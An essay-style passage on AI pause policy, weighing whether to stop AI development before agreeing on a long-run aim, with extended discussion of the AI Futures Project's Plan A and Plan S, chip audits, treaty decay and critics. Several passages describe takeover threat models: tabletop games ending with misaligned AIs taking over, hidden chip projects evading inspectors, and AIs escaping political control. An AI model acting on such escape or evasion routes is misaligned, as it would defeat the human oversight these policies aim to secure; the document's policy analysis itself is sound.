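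Manheim thought restrictions could plausibly delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe governments would keep a rule once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. Alexander thought that treaties usually fail because states never sign them or don't keep them, and that voters would turn against a pause once it affected their laptops. But he admitted that people a century ago would have been surprised by how thoroughly California restricts home building.

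Nobody has tested Barnett's prediction, because no such pause has begun. Drafters could answer both of his points without specifying an end-state. His argument about proof is a strong objection to standards such as "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but a weaker one to an authority that is allowed to accept a small remaining risk, as regulators of medicines and aircraft are. His second point depends on what happens to chips, so drafters could limit chip production during the pause and lift the limit in steps.

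Some views about the long run matter for how long to pause. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he also thought it more than 50% likely that within a century a world without AI would suffer a catastrophe such as an engineered plague or sink into poverty and misrule. He could therefore support short, well-timed pauses while regarding a permanent halt as a disaster. Someone who expected the world to do well without AI could accept the same short pause and would have much less reason to worry if it lasted longer. This is evidence for the weak form of the thesis, although the two differ mostly in their forecasts. After the debate, Manheim thought that nearly all the participants' differences were of this kind and that evidence would eventually lead them to agree.

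Later events have shown how hard it is to time a surgical pause. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People who said in 2023 that they would pause when AI began to speed up its own development now have some reason to think the time has come, though no law obliges a company to agree with them.

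### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

The people who signed the pause letter for different reasons had reached what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they agreed on what to do and set aside the question of why. Governments that could not have agreed on where rights come from produced the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the same way. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements for AI policy when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to settle their underlying disagreement soon.

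Stix and Maas had in mind researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others who worry about far more powerful systems. Both groups might support rules against AI-made disinformation, the first to protect elections now and the second to keep society able to reason clearly when it faces more dangerous technology. If they quarrelled in public instead, policymakers might dismiss them as competing interest groups. Stix and Maas contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose feud became a caricature of their field, with the scientists who united against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 arms control treaty.

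This gives campaigners a respectable reason to leave their long-run target unstated. People who could hardly share one have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. 

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, speaks of advancing toward superintelligence safely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and is not even a moratorium in the usual sense. If the organisers had said whether superintelligence should ever exist, they would have lost the support of either Bengio or Moore.

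One obvious objection is that the disagreement returns when it is time to lift the measure. Stix and Maas accept that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. They regard the agreements as stopgaps, and warn that a hasty agreement on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. They also warn against wording so broad that no particular action follows from it. The phrase "safely and controllably" is close to being that broad.

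Such a coalition might break up if one group's reason for supporting a pause went away. Suppose that 30% of voters support a pause because they fear extinction, 25% because they fear for their jobs and 15% because they dislike data centres, while 30% oppose it. If researchers then solve the safety problem, the first group joins the opponents, and 60% want to lift the pause. A simple majority could lift it, but if lifting it takes two thirds of the votes, the pause would stay in place after the danger its largest group of supporters feared had passed.

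The pause could also end too early. If the government passes a generous law to protect workers while AI is still dangerous, the 25% who feared for their jobs may join the opponents. Then 55% would want to lift the pause, and a simple majority is enough to end it.

One remedy is to agree at the start on which danger the pause addresses and who will judge whether that danger has passed. Agreeing on an end-state would also be a remedy, but a more demanding one, and it would have kept the coalition from forming. With the narrower agreement, the voters who care about jobs could pursue a separate law with its own conditions. They would have to accept that the pause might end before they had what they wanted, and some of them would probably refuse to join. Drafters can therefore expect to lose some supporters by being clear about the pause's purpose, but far fewer than they would lose by insisting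 on a shared vision of the future.

### What polls and votes show

The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These percentages are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the exact questions or the number of people polled. A question about waiting for scientific agreement mentions the benefit of delay, and people might answer differently if it also mentioned a downside, such as later cures for disease.

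The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. People who didn't support the status quo may have wanted slightly more regulation or had no opinion, and neither answer means they oppose a race.

The 64% figure is evidence against one of the critics' complaints, that voters will not support a restriction without a hopeful picture of where it leads. Most respondents endorsed a restriction that had a purpose and an exit condition but no end-state. But agreeing with a pollster doesn't commit respondents to anything, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them would change their vote over the issue or keep supporting a ban for ten years.

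Votes on data centres are a better sign of what moves people to act. In the local votes of 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres cited electricity bills, water use and pollution. They needed no vision of a society with or without superintelligence, because they were objecting to a building that a vote could stop.

For the same reason, the results are weak evidence of how many people support a compute cap. A resident who worries about her electricity bill might welcome a data centre that brought its own power supply, and a cap on training runs would not help her if the data centre kept running existing models. A company that loses a local vote can also build elsewhere, so many local victories might barely change the world's computing power. These places also aren't a representative sample of the country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

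Even much better polls would not show that a restriction was justified. Majorities have supported many unjust laws, and a voter's opinion is not evidence about whether an AI system will escape control. Public opinion matters more to who may impose a risk on everyone else. That is presumably why the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support as well as scientific agreement. Under this rule, the prohibition would stay in place if the public were evenly divided, which favours the people who want to wait.

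## Whether to stop first or settle the aim first

In 2026, people who wanted AI slowed down argued about whether to choose a long-run aim first. Krueger, who would make that choice after a stop, compared the situation in April to a house on fire. The owner puts the fire out before she thinks about whether to keep living there. Then she checks that nothing is still smouldering, assesses the damage, including any she caused while fighting the fire, and works out why it started. Finally, she decides whether to turn the stove on again.

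Krueger expects it to take a while before enough people understand AI well enough to help decide what follows a pause. But he would worry about those later questions sooner if uncertainty about them prevented the pause.

### What the fire analogy leaves out

As the analogy shows, a danger can be reason enough to act. It would be a serious mistake to stop anyone from putting out the fire until there were plans for the new kitchen.

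But the owner of a burning house knows what she is going back to, because she knows what the house was like before the fire. Krueger could reply that we also know what a world with today's AI and nothing stronger is like, since we already live in it. That world would still forgo any benefits that better AI could have brought, such as new medicines, and the loss would grow each year.

A house fire also stays out once it is out, whereas AI development could restart after a stop because the chips, the researchers and the published methods would all survive. Governments would have to keep preventing a restart for as long as they wanted the stop to last, much as a fire in a coal seam, which can burn underground for decades, has to be contained. The people who pay for that work can reasonably ask how long it will take and what they will get for it.

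Krueger's fire analogy supports a temporary halt to large training runs much better than it supports destroying the world's chip factories. A halt is like hosing down a kitchen, which commits the owner to very little. Destroying the factories is more like pulling down the houses next door to make a firebreak, as Londoners did in 1666, because that decides much of the street's future.

The reader who told Krueger that stopping with no plan was a weak message and bad policy wanted to reverse Krueger's sequence. People would first discuss what AI should do, then stop whatever fell outside that. The reader's model was the political campaign on "affordability", which promises voters something good instead of a slower decline. This might work for a narrow use of AI that most people agree on, but for superintelligence it would delay the stop until people settled the disagreement that Krueger wants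 to postpone.

The reader also worried about how much AI society has already deployed, but a stop need not end its use. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes equipment that would let existing data centres keep serving customers but prevent big training runs.

### Alexander's demand for a vision

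Scott Alexander took nearly the opposite view in July. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents a scenario he helped the AI Futures Project write, he says that to regulate AI or react to it, "you need to know what you're aiming for", and that people can't picture AI going well. When a politician proposes a data centre ban, promises job retraining or wants to gut safety rules to compete with China, Alexander wants voters to ask where that would lead and whether the outcome would be as good as Plan A.

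The claim that regulators must settle their aim before they act is too strong as a general rule. The planners at Lake Tahoe halted construction because they did not yet know what they were aiming for, and they had good reason to. Alexander's better argument is that somebody has to think several steps ahead, because he expects AI to move too fast for governments to deal with each problem as it comes up.

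Alexander also asks for less in his question to the politician than in his slogan. He treats Plan A as a worked-out alternative that other proposals should beat. Comparing a ban with an available alternative follows Sen's recommendation and doesn't require an ideal. A supporter of the ban could answer Alexander without offering a vision of the future, by showing that the ban prevents a disaster and leaves Plan A possible later, or that Plan A would probably fail.

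Kokotajlo makes a more modest claim for planning than Alexander does. He told 80,000 Hours that if people succeed, they will do it by muddling through, but that their chances depend heavily on how well they have prepared. Alexander hopes Plan A will be available when a crisis makes governments look for a plan. Krueger's exception allows for this kind of preparation, since a government may find it easier to stop if it already has a plausible plan.

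### What Plan A proposes

In its announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but a US president elected in 2028 proposes a joint regime to China.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side may audit. Companies must publish their training methods, but not their finished models. Each country still regulates its own companies.

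All training stops for about six months in 2029 while the inspectors set up. Development then resumes under a ceiling on how capable AI may be, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they halt development again, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. During this halt the AIs work in closely guarded data centres, where many of them research alignment.

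Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. An AI would have the final say over nuclear weapons, for example, while elected leaders would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows the same year. The date could slip, despite the title. Kokotajlo says the halt could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

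Plan A therefore has a target in all four senses that people might mean. Its main purpose is to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and its exit condition is very high confidence in alignment. An intermediate aim is a world in the late 2030s where powerful AI is spread across many companies and countries and is still under human control. The end-state is a civilisation protected by trusted AIs that goes on to settle space.

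Publishing the end-state put some readers off. Kokotajlo says that many people were "really freaked out" by the ending. Part of him thinks the team should have left it out, but he also thinks people need to face such possibilities and propose something better if they dislike them. In *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant finds the idea of handing control to AI within little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". A reader like that might still have accepted the chip audits and the six-month halt. This supports Krueger's view that people who could agree on stopping will disagree about what comes next.

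### Reasons for not going slower

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, but no longer than necessary. Alexander lists three of the group's reasons and adds one of his own.

Most importantly, treaties decay. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group itself sees about a 48% chance of its own proposed deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good order, a 14% chance of lasting thirty and a 7% chance of lasting forty.

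The second reason is hidden chips. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and assumes China secretly uses the other 1.5% to build military AI. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In a discussion of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the group estimated a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

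Training also gets cheaper, which makes secret projects harder to find. Alexander thinks the deal would therefore last a few decades at most, unless governments adopt authoritarian methods or hold back the whole economy. He adds, as he did in the 2023 debate, that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help them avoid.

These numbers come from judgement and modelling. The whaling moratorium has lasted longer than Alexander's two examples, but a country that left an AI deal might gain an enormous advantage, so arms control is a better comparison than whaling.

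### Plan S and what the extra time would be for

The scenario also sketches four other plans. In three of them, the United States keeps racing China, with varying degrees of caution. In the fourth, Plan S, governments shut down AI development. The major powers strictly ban AI research, which becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows to a tenth of its former speed or less.

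According to advice from the scenario, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends mainly on two forecasts. Plan S is better if the deal would be stable and stronger AI would add little to safety research or make it too dangerous. If the deal is likely to break down and the AIs could safely do useful research first, Plan A is better, because even a deal that broke down after three years would have allowed three years of that research. The group is unsure which plan is better, and its preferred version of Plan S also ends with development resuming after the world has had several years to think.

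Two people who hope for the same future can choose different plans because they disagree about diplomacy or computer science. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that evidence that such deals can last for decades would be a strong argument for something like Plan S. He also said that anyone who is really afraid of regulators approving a dangerous AI should choose Plan S.

People also disagree about how to use the time. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter asked why Plan S did not include human intelligence enhancement, which might mean genetic changes that make later generations smarter. The commenter suspected that people may be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, but thought smarter people might solve it or find a way to avoid needing to. The commenter argued that nobody would be discussing the danger if everyone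 were 3 standard deviations (45 IQ points) less intelligent, so a world that much more intelligent would probably have options that nobody can see today.

A member of the project replied that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster, since many of the people building it now are already very intelligent. He listed other ways to use the time, such as improving public debate and making developers prove that their systems are safe. He also thought that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would take at least forty years, because a first generation would have to grow up before most parents accepted the idea.

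That estimate matters more than the argument about IQ. By the group's figures, the deal would have only about a 7% chance of surviving forty years in good order. Someone who wants to wait for a smarter generation therefore needs a measure that still slows AI after the agreement behind it has failed.

### Building more chips or fewer

Plan A calls for many more chips. More compute lets researchers use methods that are safer but less efficient, such as AI that reasons in readable text, and it supports rapid economic growth. One commenter in the same discussion preferred what he called "Plan A*", which would severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms keep improving slowly. He thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

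Another commenter would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the treaty then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. He hoped to wait much longer, because he thought the next century might bring the world as much peace and democracy as Europe has gained since 1926.

A member of the project thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips, which would have little advantage in a world full of audited data centres, might have a decisive one if nobody else had any. The commenter replied that chips wear out in about five years, and that governments willing to blow up their own chip factories would quickly bomb a hidden one.

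| Proposal | Expected delay | Main use of the time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About ten years, longer if alignment stays unsolved | Safety research by AI as capable as top experts | Many more, in audited data centres |
| "Plan A*" | 15 to 30 years | Slow improvement of algorithms | Strict limits on supply |
| Plan S, in the version the group likes best | Several years before development resumes | Public debate and planning | No stronger models trained on them |
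| Dismantling the supply chain | Decades, perhaps a century | Waiting for a more peaceful world | Most advanced chips and their factories destroyed |

The same disagreement affects the rules on research. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods so that outsiders can spot dangerous work and rivals have less reason to race. A third commenter wanted a law against sharing new methods, because open publication has driven so much of AI's progress. Members of the project objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. This is a good case for the weak form of the thesis, because drafters could not choose well between the two rules without first deciding whether supervised development should continue, which favors openness, or the research should stop, which favors secrecy.

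Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, argues against the build-up of new chips. It compares them to dry wood stacked inside a city with a fire at the gates. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute might take two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). In 2040 it might take less than a day.

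How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. The build-up could do a lot of harm if limited compute would have prevented a sudden intelligence explosion and the risk was 10%, but if an explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, the reviewer questions whether speed is the main danger and expects the risk to depend more on how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins, which would be more by then.

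The AI Futures Project would address the danger by making the chips easy to destroy. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could seize them, and the owner would wreck its own chips to prevent this. Davidson doubts that a government would actually punish cheating this way. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here that fear would protect a country that cheated, because the country that punished it would lose its own data centres too. To prevent rebuilding, the punishing country would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

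Davidson is not sure which plan is safer, but he would begin by limiting chips because that keeps more options open. If the limit turned out to be a mistake, governments could build more chips, though it would take time, whereas reversing a build-up would require persuading people to destroy a large part of their own wealth. Kokotajlo argues nearly the reverse, that governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He is right about what is physically possible, but Davidson's point is about what governments would be willing to do. Kokotajlo has said he would be very happy with Davidson's version.

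### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project tests its policy by writing a detailed story in which governments adopt it. According to Alexander, the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as the group would expect, including by trying to cheat. Kokotajlo says everything in the story except the main recommendations is a prediction.

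With this method, the writers have to deal with problems they could skip in a one-page proposal. To find out whether China could cheat, they described a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. They worked out how much electricity it would need, how the chips would get there and how fast its AI would improve. Publishing the story let other people look for mistakes. Feedback persuaded Kokotajlo that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, instead of starting with the deal.

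The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most of the scenarios began a few months before AI could automate AI research, and these usually ended with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

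In roughly two games, the players restricted compute but did not arrange to monitor how companies used it. They learned little about alignment in several years, because few people could work with strong models. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Critics of an aimless pause expect this outcome, though the players lacked a plan for using the time, not a vision of the society to follow.

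Two games prove very little, because the people who favour Plan A designed them and whoever plays the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned. A detailed story has a similar weakness, because detail makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plan depends on ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%.

The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip factories started from the same premises and wrote a short scenario that reaches a different conclusion. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use, and the AI also becomes slightly cleverer. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about fish near an ocean data centre. By the time it reacts, rivals have copied the method, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic fight. Neither his scenario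 nor Plan A is proof, but his shows how much Plan A relies on alert regulators.

The method can also blur what a plan recommends. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, criticized it because readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. For instance, in the story the United States pays its citizens a dividend from AI's profits and gives foreigners less. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run, but he included the gap because he thinks it would happen. A stated long-run target should make clear whether a detail like that is a goal.

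### Critics of the premise, the deal and the politics

The most basic objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Mowshowitz respects critics who say so plainly, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if nobody would build superintelligence before 2050. Other critics think the plan would stop AI development too late. One commenter on the round-up argued that a million AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape political control within a few years, whatever rules people made for them.

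*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the treaty explains how the United States and China would watch each other and how each could destroy the other's chips, but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to settle disputes through regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

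A member of the scenario's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this arrangement would be much better than none. That may be so, but Plan A, despite its detailed end-state, still does not settle who judges whether its exit condition has been met. The same gap weakens the Statement on Superintelligence, which also names no authority to decide what is safe. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

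The same critic worries that inspectors who can see what every data centre is doing could also read what people ask their AIs. The plan lets some computers run without keeping records, but it caps them worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap for computers without this privacy protection is a million times higher, and a middle category has partial protection. The author replied that Plan A could work with a much larger private share. Plan S may not avoid the problem either, since the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks slowing research tenfold would take massive and intrusive surveillance.

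Many critics doubt that governments would agree to any of this. China might not think it needs a deal. It is perhaps eight months behind in AI, but it leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. According to 80,000 Hours, the group's members give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, while Friedman cites a range of 3–15%.

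Campaigners can try to raise a recommendation's chance of adoption, so a low chance is not in itself a good reason to reject it. Mowshowitz points out that lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments seemed impossible until Covid arrived. But if politics can change that much, nobody can confidently dismiss Plan S as unrealistic either. The participant who found the handover abhorrent thought political momentum already favoured Plan S.

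The policy analyst Séb Krier objects to planning on this scale. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group denies that it wants a central planner for the world's AI and says it treats the lack of one as a constraint. Mowshowitz reports that Krier would rather muddle through, and answers that even people who muddle through do better if they have worked out their options.

### How long the choice can wait

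Supporters of Plan A and Plan S could begin with many of the same measures. Kokotajlo wants the United States to track AI chips, protect whistleblowers, hire experts who can evaluate AI, and perhaps limit companies to 20% of their compute for research. None of these measures commits a government to building superintelligence or to never building it. Tracking chips would also help create the off switch that MIRI wants before its moratorium.

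Even a complete halt could come before the choice of aim. Kokotajlo says the two countries could send people to each other's data centres today to check that the chips were off, although this would be very costly. New data centres with proper monitoring would take another 6 to 18 months to build. During those months the two plans would be almost the same, and Krueger would be right that nobody has to settle the aim first.

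The plans diverge once someone has to decide whether to build more chips. In Davidson's reading of the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year at first, so a government that delays the decision while construction continues has largely decided to build. If it bans construction for now, it can still choose Plan A later. Waiting for decades would be riskier, because the treaty might fail and hidden projects would have longer to catch up.
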